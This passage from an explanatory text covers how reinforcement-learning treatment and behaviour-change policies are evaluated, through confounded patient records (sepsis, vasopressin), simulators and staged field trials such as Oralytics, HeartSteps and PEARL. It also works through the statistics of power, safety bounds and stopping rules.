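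Policies are harder to judge from records when rewards arrive late. Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, note that in medicine and teaching the outcome that matters, such as survival or a final test score, usually comes only at the end. Their method estimates a reward for each step, partly by averaging over people with similar recorded histories. It beat existing methods on sepsis records and on data from a tutoring system. But it assumes that people with similar records are in a similar condition, and doctors often act on differences that aren't recorded.

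### Sicker patients get more treatment

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Suppose 200 patients with sepsis have records that look identical. A doctor at the bedside can see that 100 of them are much sicker, perhaps from a change in the colour of their skin, but nobody records it. A certain drug would lower the death rate from 60% to 50% among the sicker patients and from 20% to 10% among the others.

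Doctors give the drug to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. Among the 100 treated patients, 40 of the sicker ones and 2 of the others die, for a total of 42 deaths. Among the 100 untreated patients, 12 of the sicker ones and 16 of the others die, for a total of 28. The drug saves lives in both groups, but in the records it seems to raise mortality by 14 percentage points.

A learning algorithm would select a policy of not using the drug. Importance sampling would also favor that policy, with an estimated mortality of 28% if nobody got the drug and 42% if everybody did. The true figures are 40% and 30%. More records would not correct these estimates, and a doubly robust estimate would also be wrong, because its model and its weights lack the same information.

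The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. If doctors withhold an aggressive treatment from patients who are certain to die, the patients who receive it will survive more often than those who don't, even if the treatment has no effect.

Something like this may have happened with an early sepsis policy by Aniruddh Raghu and others, which recommended *less* aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Raghu's team attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Riachi and colleagues recount a different explanation from Omer Gottesman and others. The reward penalised high organ failure scores, so rewards were low for the sickest patients whatever the doctors did. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, so the data linked aggressive treatment to low rewards and had no records of what happened to such patients without treatment.

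### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from patient records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. It chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The team grouped similar patient states and used intensive-care records to estimate how patients moved between these groups after different doses. They set a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, then computed the policy with the highest expected reward.

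The result depended on how they grouped the patients, so they repeated the process with 500 groupings. They used weighted importance sampling to estimate the value of each policy and chose the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. Using the lower bound guards against policies whose estimates are based on a few patients, but only partly against the winner's curse. If 500 equally good policies had independent errors, the largest overestimate would average about three standard deviations, while a 95% lower bound is less than two standard deviations below the estimate. The 500 policies were estimated from the same patients, so the real bias was probably smaller.

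Komorowski and colleagues estimated a higher value for the policy than for the doctors' own treatment. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended.

A harmful policy can produce that second result, even though the result sounds like a direct test. In the invented example above, 28% of patients whose doctors followed the rule "never give the drug" died, compared with 42% of patients whose doctors broke it. Yet 20 more of the 200 patients would die if every doctor followed the rule than if every doctor gave the drug.

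*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which Komorowski co-authored, had warned of such problems a few months before the AI Clinician appeared. It explains that an evaluation can mislead if it summarises patients' histories poorly, if its estimates have high variance, or if its improvised measures of success are confounded. A poor summary might, for example, group a patient whose blood pressure is recovering with one whose pressure is collapsing. Russell Jeter and others responded directly to the AI Clinician in 2019. They examined the treatment it would give to individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment.

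A large trial in emergency departments also gives reason to doubt that big gains are available. It compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors, and doctors who reviewed it for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted no difference in mortality after 90 days. The trial changed the balance for whole groups of patients, so it does not rule out a benefit from adjusting doses to each person. But any such benefit would have to come from choosing the right patients for each approach, which is the hardest thing to learn from confounded records.

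In *Rewards and reprimands*, a 2022 post for the University of York, Komorowski and Paul Festor explain that a safety review found the AI Clinician had no fixed rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous choices. Doctors on the team then described clearly wrong decisions, such as giving more fluid to a patient already overloaded with it, or not treating very low blood pressure. The team changed the reward to penalize these choices and retrained the policy.

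The new version made fewer unsafe recommendations than either the original or the doctors in the records, and its estimated survival rate remained high. The comparison with the original is more convincing, because some doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for doses that look unsafe in the records. The survival estimate still came from records and has the weaknesses described above. A penalty also makes a dangerous choice less likely without ruling it out, so a developer who wants to exclude it completely has to block the action.

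In 2022 the team was preparing to test the system in a mock intensive-care unit, to see how doctors respond to its advice and when they trust it. Such a test can show whether a doctor would catch a dangerous suggestion, but not whether the doses the system suggests are better for patients.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to start one drug. In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low, and doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it. If that isn't enough, they can add vasopressin, but guidelines are unclear about when. The team learned a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on those of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

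The rule decides every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start treatment. A patient can start only once, so there are 121 possible courses of treatment (one for each hour, plus never) instead of the 2¹²⁰ that 120 separate yes-or-no decisions would allow. The records are therefore much more likely to be sufficient to evaluate the rule, even though importance sampling failed in the earlier example with only twenty yes-or-no decisions.

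The rule still differs a great deal from what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time of starting, after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

For at least 56% of the patients, the rule would have started vasopressin although their doctors never gave it. Other patients would have received the drug under the rule and also got it from their doctors, and the starting hour matched for 14% of these patients.

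The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. Among 628 further patients from the Californian hospitals, the estimated gain was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, so these few hundred records could not establish whether the rule was better than the doctors' choices.

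Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared mortality hour by hour, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were 19% lower when a patient's treatment agreed with the rule.

They tested for confounding in several ways. One test calculates how strong an influence missing from the records would have to be to explain all of the lower mortality. It could do so if it made treatment that agreed with the rule 1.46 times as likely and also reduced the risk of death by the same amount. By the same formula, a strength of only about 1.27 would be enough to move the upper end of the confidence interval to no effect. The records did not include the source of the infection or when surgeons drained or removed it, and either could plausibly matter that much.

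Another test checked whether agreement with the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one. It was not, but this test could not have detected a hidden difference in severity, because how sick patients are does not affect whether they die in an odd or an even hour. In a third, more informative test, agreement with an arbitrary rule, which started vasopressin two hours after shock began, was not linked to lower mortality.

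The result also depended on choices that have little to do with medicine. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, gave each part of the reward equal weight, or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortened the planning horizon from 100 hours to 20.

*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help doctors interpret such studies, urges caution about the finding on earlier vasopressin because the benefit is larger than expected. It compares the finding with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together suggest a reduction of about 5% in the risk of death, with a range from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. The comparison is inexact, because odds and risks are different measures and the trials did not test this rule. The guide also mentions some evidence that timing matters, from an earlier trial in which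 vasopressin seemed to help mainly the less severely ill. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor, points out in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

A small Spanish study shows how easily following a rule can look beneficial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg per kg per minute. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. No vasopressin trial gives reason to expect that timing alone would make a 22-point difference. Doctors may have departed from the protocol mainly when a patient was unusual or already doing badly. De Nadal warns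 that the study cannot show cause and effect.

Early vasopressin may cause irregular heartbeats. Among the 57 patients in the same study who were treated outside the protocol, 9 of the 19 who got the drug early developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 5 of the 38 who got it late or not at all. These numbers are small, and the same confounding applies. But the learned rule would give the drug to far more people, and its reward did not include heart rhythm.

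There seems to be no trial of the learned rule yet, though HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use it in hospitals. The closest large trial began before their study appeared. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of two fixed thresholds at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates monthly between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg per kg per minute and starting it at 0.4. Doctors can depart from the threshold, but the analysis counts every patient under the threshold in force when they entered the trial, so those departures cannot create a false benefit like the one the Spanish figures may contain.

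The team planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. Find Trial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a smaller trial in Cleveland that also compares earlier and later use. Either trial could show whether starting early helps on average, but not whether an algorithm chooses when to start better than a fixed threshold does.

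### A simulator that regulators accept

Type 1 diabetes shows what a simulator can do when scientists understand the biology. People with this disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many use a controller, a program that reads a sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator, introduced earlier, in place of animal tests of such controllers. (*Towards Effective Patient Simulators* calls it a replacement for clinical trials, but developers still have to test controllers on people.)

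Several things make this possible. The equations describe known processes, such as how fast the gut absorbs sugar and how insulin moves it into the tissues, so they can predict the effect of a dose that no patient in the data received. A sensor measures the result every few minutes, so a wrong prediction about a meal shows up within hours. By contrast, no measurement can check the prediction that a dead sepsis patient would have lived on another dose. The regulator also accepts the simulator only as a way to show that a controller is safe enough to try on people, not to predict how much healthier its users will be after five years.

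*Towards Effective Patient Simulators* reports that the 32 people whose data were used to check the simulator's equations had an average age of 38, so the check is little evidence that the equations hold for a toddler or a frail 80-year-old. The simulator has no built-in reward, so a later program called Simglucose adds one for reinforcement learning, based on an index of how dangerous each blood sugar level is. A policy trained in Simglucose depends on that choice of reward as well as on the equations.

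The equations don't determine how the user behaves, so the tester must still specify this, including whether the user tells the controller about each meal and estimates its size correctly. Suppose a tester simulates a month with 90 meals and has the user announce every one. A real user who forgets to announce one in ten would have nine surges in blood sugar that the test did not include.

Testers can add missed meals and forgotten doses by hand, and the equations will predict the body's response reasonably well. It is harder to simulate how a controller can change its user's behavior. People may stop announcing meals if the controller copes well without the announcements, or switch off an alarm that goes off three times a night. The brushing app had the same problem, and knowing more about insulin does not help predict these changes in behavior.

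### What records can decide

Patient records can help rule out a policy, but a poor estimate alone is not enough. In the sepsis example, the better policy had the worse estimate. The case for rejecting a policy is stronger if doctors inspect its choices and find some that are plainly dangerous, such as withholding treatment from the sickest patients, or if the harm in the records is too large for any plausible hidden factor to explain. An analyst may also find that too few past patients were treated as the new policy would treat them for the records to be useful in judging it. A favourable estimate is then unreliable, though this does not prove that the policy is harmful.

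Setting limits on actions is also a sound use of patient records. A developer can block doses far outside the range that similar patients have received, or treatment combinations that doctors agree are harmful, without estimating how much the policy helps patients. But a limit based on past practice allows whatever mistakes doctors were already making, so clinicians need to review it.

Patient records are most valuable for choosing which treatment policies to test in a trial. Kalimouttou and colleagues could compare rules for vasopressin on thousands of past patients at little cost and no risk, while a trial can usually compare only two or three. Their result is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, but a weak reason to adopt the rule without one.

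Records are far more useful when someone assigned the treatments at random, as with the coin-toss reminders in the earlier example. Hargrave and colleagues' best algorithm produced a policy that scored 79 points on one of the diseases when they trained it on simulated patients from a randomised trial, but only 54 when they trained it on simulated patients under standard care. With the same change in training data, another algorithm's score fell from 77 to −60, far worse than the standard care it had learned from.

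## How to run a field trial of a learning system

Only a field trial can show how people respond to a policy that nobody has used before. It also exposes participants to whatever the simulator or the records left out. A careful team therefore gives the system control in stages and decides in advance what it must know before starting the next stage.

### From silent running to wider use

The first stage of testing a program that recommends when to start a drug in intensive care is *silent running*, in which the program receives live data and records its recommendations, but nobody sees them. The team learns how often data arrive late, how often the program crashes, how often patients differ from those in its training records, and how often it makes a recommendation that clinicians consider dangerous. Simulation is useful here for finding bugs, because the team can cut off a simulated blood-pressure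 feed a thousand times and check that the program still works properly. Silent running can't show how patients respond to the program, because its recommendations don't affect their care. Before moving on, the team should find and fix the cause of every dangerous recommendation, and clinicians should review a sample of the cases where they and the program disagreed.

Next, the program gives advice and a professional approves or rejects it. The team measures how often professionals accept the advice, why they reject it, and whether they catch mistakes. A high acceptance rate may mean that the advice is good or that busy staff have stopped reading it, so the team can plant some bad recommendations in simulated cases to see which is true. The program should not act on anyone without approval until professionals catch nearly all of these.

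Records from the advice stage are hard to learn from because of the confounding described earlier. Doctors may, for instance, refuse the drug for patients who look frail. Choosing at random which cases come with advice avoids this problem when the team compares outcomes. In a brushing app, no dentist could vet two decisions a day for every user, but staff can approve the messages and the limits on how often the app sends them. (The next section covers a prescribing pilot in Utah that loosens physicians' review in steps.)

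The third stage is a small randomised pilot, in which the system acts on its own within limits. The pilot tests the whole chain from sensor to person, and shows how many people drop out and how much their responses vary. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot of Oralytics with ten people in spring 2023, before the main trial began that autumn. A pilot of that size can expose a broken data connection, but it is far too small to show a benefit.

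Simulation is most useful around the time of the pilot. It helps the team choose among algorithms by trying them on test beds built from earlier studies, and it helps them decide how large the main trial should be. To check a proposed size, the team simulates the whole trial several hundred times with a chosen true effect and counts how often the planned analysis detects that effect. If the analysis detects it in 80% of the runs, the trial has 80% *power*.

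A sample size chosen by simulation depends on how varied the simulated people are. The REINFORCE trial, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024), tested personalised text messages for people with diabetes. The researchers planned to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of doses that patients took, and assumed a standard deviation of 12.5 points between patients. The actual standard deviation was about 30 points. The number of patients needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so an 80% chance of detecting that difference would have required about 140 patients per group instead of 25. Simulators whose people are too alike, such as those built for HeartSteps, would make a trial too small in the same way.

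The fourth stage is a larger trial that compares the system with the alternatives and measures the outcome it is meant to improve, which is often different from the reward. *LowSalt4Life 2* is a trial of an app meant to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. According to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), the app's algorithm is designed to send reminders when the person is likely to open the app within the next 30 minutes. A policy could be very good at getting people to open the app without changing what they eat. Before wider use, the team should have evidence that the system beats a sensible simple rule on the outcome that matters, and that any serious harm is rare enough for the number of people who will be exposed.

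In the last stage, the team extends the system to new clinics or schools a few at a time and keeps measuring. It can leave a small random share of users on the old policy for comparison. Rare harms may first appear at this stage, because earlier stages involve too few people to reveal them. The team can also rebuild its simulator from the trial's data and use it to screen proposed changes.

### Randomising every decision

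A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each participant at every decision point, instead of only once as in a conventional trial. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first deployment of the HeartSteps app, which randomised each person up to five times a day, about two and a half hours apart. With 37 people and 42 days, that allows up to 7,770 randomised decisions. The app sent nothing if its sensors showed that the person was unavailable, for instance because they were already walking.

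Researchers then compare the steps people took after a suggestion with the steps they took at similar moments without one. Hidden moods do not bias the comparison, as with the coin-toss reminders earlier. The same data can show whether suggestions work better in the morning than in the evening, or in the first week than in the sixth.

This comparison measures the effect of one more suggestion, given all those the person has already had. If suggestions gradually wear someone out, they may walk less whether or not they have just received one, and the comparison won't show the decline. To learn whether the whole programme does more good than harm, the team also needs a group of people who don't receive it.

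When a learning algorithm takes over the randomisation, it shifts the probabilities towards the action that seems better. The shift makes later analysis less precise. If the algorithm sends a prompt with probability *p* at each of *n* decisions, and the outcomes have standard deviation *σ*, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

*σ*²/(*np*(1 − *p*)).

The team needs the fewest decisions for a given precision when *p*, the probability of sending a prompt, is 0.5. It needs about 1.6 times as many at 0.8 and about 25 times as many at 0.99. An Oralytics participant with a constant probability of 0.99 would have, on average, only 1.4 decisions out of 140 without a prompt. At a probability of 1 there would be none, so the team could not use the data to estimate what happens without prompts, however many people took part. The algorithm also could not detect whether prompts had stopped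 working better than no prompt.

For these reasons, Oralytics keeps the probability of a prompt within a fixed range that excludes 0 and 1. As a result, the app sometimes takes the action that seems worse. With a minimum of 0.2, for example, it would send a prompt in about one in five situations where prompts are known to annoy people. That is tolerable for a toothbrushing reminder but not for a dangerous dose. Trella and colleagues note that in a trial where an action may have side effects, such as giving a drug, the patient's current condition should limit which actions the algorithm can choose.

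### Oralytics from day to day

The Oralytics trial recruited patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. Its 79 participants each used the app for 70 days and shared a single model, which the algorithm updated weekly. The team had registered the design and wanted to avoid improvised changes that would leave other scientists unable to tell exactly what the participants had received. The team therefore had to decide before the trial what would happen when something broke.

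A *fallback* is a safe action or procedure, fixed in advance, that takes over when the learning system fails. Oralytics had three:

- Each morning the system built a schedule of prompts for all of a participant's remaining days. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had stored.
- If the system could not build a schedule, it gave every decision a 50% chance of a prompt.
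- If a record was missing or malformed, the system kept what it had but left it out of the weekly update.

The schedule was less personalized for days further ahead. The first day was based on the participant's current state. The next two weeks were based on the latest brushing figures and the assumption that the participant had not opened the app. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent.

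The trial needed all three fallbacks. Trella and colleagues list two occasions when the learning service went down for two days. The first affected 23 people and the second 24, and their phones followed stored schedules. After three database failures, between one and five people received schedules based on coin tosses. On eight days the system could not get one participant's app data, so it left the affected records out of its updates.

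A coin toss works well as a fallback here because sending a prompt and not sending one are both safe. The probability of each outcome is also known, so the data remain usable. An insulin controller would instead need a safe default, such as the pump's usual preset rate.

Despite the fallbacks, an engineering error caused the system to save seven participants' data incorrectly, which left 72 participants for analysis. The lost data covered 980 of the 11,060 decisions, or about 9%.

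Staff and software checked for problems at three levels of severity. Red problems could harm participants' experience or ruin the data, for example by sending someone far too many prompts or almost none. Yellow problems stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green ones needed only documentation so that later analyses could allow for them. Automatic emails reported many of the failures, and staff checked a dashboard every day. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither Oralytics nor MiWaves, the cannabis app, assigned an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the allowed range.

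Some of the more serious failures occurred outside the algorithm. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The program that passed on the algorithm's schedules had not waited long enough to receive them all, and had sent some participants blank ones. The team classed this as green because the algorithm itself needed no repair, although those participants went without their prompts until the next business day.

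On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list of participants was not updated, and one person received the decision meant for another. A simulator of human responses would not reveal mistakes like these, but a rehearsal of the whole software system could, if some of its made-up participants left partway through.

These checks cover data, software and the number of prompts. A team worried about a regular brusher stopping for a week needs a separate alarm, because this can happen while every component is working.

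### What the algorithm learned

After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulator from the data of the 72 remaining participants, modeling each participant separately. They simulated the trial 500 times with a learning system that used one shared model and 500 times with one that used a separate model for each participant. Participants averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing per session with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models. At the 25th percentile of participants, the results differed by no more than a tenth of a second. Sharing data therefore did not harm weaker brushers in this simulator, but it made much less difference than in the tests before the trial.

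They also asked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. An algorithm that chooses at random can appear to have found a pattern by luck, so they used a method from *Did we personalize?* (2023). They changed the simulator so that prompts had no advantage in one chosen situation, then ran the learning algorithm through 500 simulated trials and recorded how strongly it came to favour prompts there anyway. If it favoured them much more strongly in the real trial than in these runs, luck is an unlikely explanation.

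They did this for 16 situations. The algorithm had learned to favour a prompt in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few recent prompts and had not opened the app the day before, and the real trial stood out clearly there. It had learned that a prompt does not help in the morning for people who were already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app, and the real trial stood out there too. But for poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts and had not opened the app, an apparently rising benefit looked just like the lucky runs. Without the resampling, the team might have built the next version around that apparent benefit.

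With 16 situations, one or two may stand out by chance even under this test. The analysis also doesn't show whether people brushed better than they would have without the app. The team planned a separate main analysis of the effect of prompts and a second trial to test the whole programme.

The second trial was due to start in spring 2025, but a registry entry reproduced in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* now gives a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial will randomise 230 adults from community dental clinics in California to standard instruction alone or with the learning app, and follow them for 19 weeks. The trial can show whether the app as a whole improves brushing, but not how much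 the learning adds, because no group will receive the same messages at random times.

### Compared with what?

The early results for HeartSteps had no control group. When Liao and colleagues first reported on its learning algorithm, eight people had used it for more than a week. In the half hour after each decision time, they took on average 125 more steps than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved.

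A much larger trial shows how misleading such a comparison can be. PEARL (unrelated to the tutoring simulator of that name) tested daily messages that encourage Fitbit users to walk more. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,463 US adults to four groups. One group got no messages, and the other three got one a day. The system chose the message's theme and time at random for one of these three groups, based on each person's answers to an initial survey for another, and with a contextual bandit for the third. The team retrained the bandit every week on the pooled data.

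In the first month, the group with the learned policy walked 676 more steps a day than before the trial. But the group without messages walked 390 more, so over half of the increase might have happened without messages. Participants enrolled between February and June, so the weather was improving for many of them, and people who join an activity study may already be planning to walk more. The table shows the learned policy's advantage over each of the other groups.

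| Comparison group | Extra steps a day, first month | Extra steps a day, second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Messages chosen at random | 218 | 147 |
| Messages chosen from a survey | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second, only the comparison with no messages was significant. The team had named four other comparisons as its main test, and none of them was significant. With its margin of error, the estimated advantage over random messages in the second month ranges from about 15 fewer steps to about 309 more. The learned policy may therefore be somewhat better than random choice, but the trial does not establish this for the outcome the team had chosen. The learned policy's messages also differed less from the random group's than the method's name suggests. The policy sent about 10% more messages about people's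 ability to be active and 7% more in the afternoon slot.

The survey-based rule did no better than random choice. It often sent messages about nearby opportunities for exercise, which users rated lowest, partly because the suggested exercise required pavements or stairs that were not there. Data on real responses thus corrected a plausible theory. Users' opinions also need to be compared with those of a control group. In the exit survey, 11% of respondents in the group that received no messages praised how well the messages had been customised for them.

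REINFORCE compared personalised text messages with no messages. Of 60 patients with diabetes, 29 received a daily text, and an algorithm chose its features, such as whether it stressed the benefits of taking medicine or the risks of not taking it. Electronic pill bottles recorded the doses. Over six months, patients who received messages took 74.3% of their doses and the others took 67.7%. With so few people, chance could easily produce that difference of 6.6 points. After Lauffenburger and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, it became 13.6 points and just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047). They chose not to include a group that received generic messages, and acknowledge that the trial therefore can't show what personalising them adds.

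In India, the non-profit ARMMAN sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Health workers have time to call only some of them. In a trial published in 2022, Aditya Mate and others used a *restless bandit* to choose whom to call. This method estimates from past records how likely each woman is to listen next week with and without a call, and selects those whose listening a call now would increase most over time. Among 23,003 women over seven weeks, its choices reduced drops in engagement by about 30% compared with the usual service, which made no such calls. Calling a third group in a fixed rotation made little difference, which suggests that the benefit depended on choosing the right people to call. The trial measured whether women listened, so it doesn't show that their health improved.

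HeartSteps shows how trials can improve a system over several rounds. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes two kinds of suggestion in the first version, one to break up long periods of sitting and one to prompt a walk of about ten minutes. Predrag Klasnja and others reported in 2019 that a walking suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by 24% on average, compared with no suggestion, but that the suggestions about sitting had no detectable effect. The team kept the walking suggestions and had an algorithm learn when to send them.

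One later deployment ran for a year in southern California, but Xu and colleagues consider the effect of its suggestions close to zero. Gazi and colleagues describe preparations for a fifth deployment, in which the reward would be a person's daily commitment to being active instead of the steps they take after a suggestion. That may be a better target, but it is harder to measure with a wristband.

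### What a clean safety record rules out

Suppose a trial ends with no serious harm to any of its *n* participants. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

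With 79 people, the bound is 3.8%, so a trial the size of Oralytics in which nobody was harmed would be compatible with harm to one user in 27. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 people if none are harmed, or about 4,700 if one is.

Decisions about the same person are not independent, so counting decisions instead of people overstates the evidence. Oralytics made 11,060 decisions, and dividing 3 by that number gives a misleadingly low figure of less than 0.03%. If some people will always come to hate the app, 140 prompts to one tolerant user provide little evidence about those people.

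The bound also assumes that the team would have noticed the harm. In PEARL, the main analysis included only 1,993 of the 3,403 people assigned to the learned policy, so even if none of those 1,993 had been harmed, the bound would be 0.15%. Some of the other 1,400 were ineligible, but others had withdrawn or stopped wearing the tracker, and people upset by the messages are more likely to be among those who stopped or withdrew. The same selection affects later research. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used ten people from the year-long HeartSteps trial, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. A simulator built from the data of people like these will include few people who give up.

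Harms that also happen without the system are harder to detect, because the team must compare two rates. If 5% of people normally stop brushing regularly and an app raises this to 6%, the app harms one user in a hundred, but a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Simulated users can't replace missing participants, because the rate at which they stop brushing is set by the developer's data and assumptions.

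Finally, the bound applies only to the policies that people in the trial received. If the algorithm later updates itself, the trial provides no direct evidence that the new policy is safe.

### When to stop, and for whom

A *stopping rule* states in advance what result would pause or end a trial. Suppose about 5% of users normally quit an app within a month, and a team would consider 20% unacceptable. The team could pause the trial as soon as three of the first 20 users quit. This rule has a 7.5% chance of pausing the trial unnecessarily if the true rate is 5%, and a 79% chance of pausing it if the true rate is 20%. A team that finds 79% too low can start with more people or accept more false alarms.

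Checking for benefit needs more caution, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. If a team tests for a difference ten times, at evenly spaced points in the trial, and stops the first time the result is significant at the 5% level, a useless system has nearly a 20% chance of passing. Statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each early test.

The stopping rule should include outcomes that are not part of the reward, such as users' anxiety in the earlier example of alarming messages. The algorithm moves away from actions that lower the reward, but nothing makes it avoid other harms. The team must also be able to return to an earlier policy.

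An acceptable average can also hide a group that does badly, and trials are usually too small to detect this. When a trial is split into two equal groups, the estimated difference in effect between them has about four times the variance of the estimated overall effect. So a team needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between men and women as large as the overall effect, and about 16 times as many to detect a difference half that large. PEARL had thousands of participants, but 86% of those analysed were women, which makes differences between men and women harder to detect.

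REINFORCE shows how fragile such results are. The messages seemed to work much better for the 34 patients whose blood sugar was closer to the target. The paper gives their gain as 36.6 points in its summary and 33.6 in its results. If 34 of the 60 patients gained 33.6 points and the average gain was 13.6, the other 26 would have done about 13 points worse with messages than without. This calculation is rough because of the statistical adjustments, and Lauffenburger and colleagues found no significant difference for that group. Still, a larger trial should check whether the messages discourage patients whose diabetes is hardest to control.

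### When participants affect one another

Ordinary trial analysis assumes that one person's treatment does not change another's outcome. This can fail when pupils in the same class share hints from a tutoring program, or when patients in the same waiting room compare messages. The trial will underestimate the tutoring program's benefits if they spread to the control group, and overestimate them if the program takes the teacher's time away from that group.

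A common solution is to randomise whole schools or clinics. *Exploring brushing and questionnaire data from a feasibility randomised control trial* describes a toothbrushing programme in which a coin toss decided whether pupils at each school got a connected toothbrush with or without text messages. But pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each adds less information. If *m* pupils per school take part and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between schools, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many pupils as one that randomises pupils individually. With 30 pupils per school and *ρ* at 0.05, that is 2.45 times as many, so 600 pupils provide about as much information as 245 independent ones.

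Another option is to switch everyone in one place back and forth between policies, as the vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho does each month. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran such *switchback* experiments before it let a continually learning algorithm match drivers with passengers. Giving one passenger a driver takes that driver away from others, so randomising individual passengers would have mixed up the two policies' effects. Switching works if the effects of one policy fade before the next begins, which is plausible for matching drivers but not for teaching, because pupils retain what they learned under the earlier policy.

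Oralytics and PEARL pooled participants' data, so one person's responses changed the model that chose messages for everyone else, including people they never met. Gazi and colleagues point out that this makes participants' data statistically dependent, and Lee and colleagues warn that some of their own margins of error may be too narrow as a result. A team could get independent results to compare by running several separate copies of the algorithm, each with its own participants, but each copy would learn more slowly.

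### Effects that fade, and learning that continues

In the first HeartSteps trial, a suggestion at the start of the study increased steps over the next half hour by 66%, but the average increase over six weeks was 14%. A one-week trial would have greatly overstated the benefit. PEARL's estimates were also lower in the second month than in the first, although the decline was small enough that it could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may have favoured immediate activity because its reward covered only the next 24 hours.

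A trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and the team should report results by week as well as overall. The team should also keep measuring for some time after the messages stop, because people may have formed a habit or come to depend on the reminders.

Fading effects are one reason to let the algorithm keep learning after the trial. Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward and the world is too complex for it to have found the best policy. They say a fixed policy goes out of date because its actions change the people it acts on, the world changes for other reasons, the goals change, and situations arise that training did not include.

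Cursor, a programming tool that suggests code, shows how well a system can learn when feedback is plentiful and quick. It handles over 400 million requests a day and can collect data and deploy a new model within about two hours. Learning this way reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the share that programmers accepted by 28%. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion in a second, but when a patient stops taking a drug or a pupil loses confidence, the harm may take months to appear, and by then the algorithm may have changed many times.

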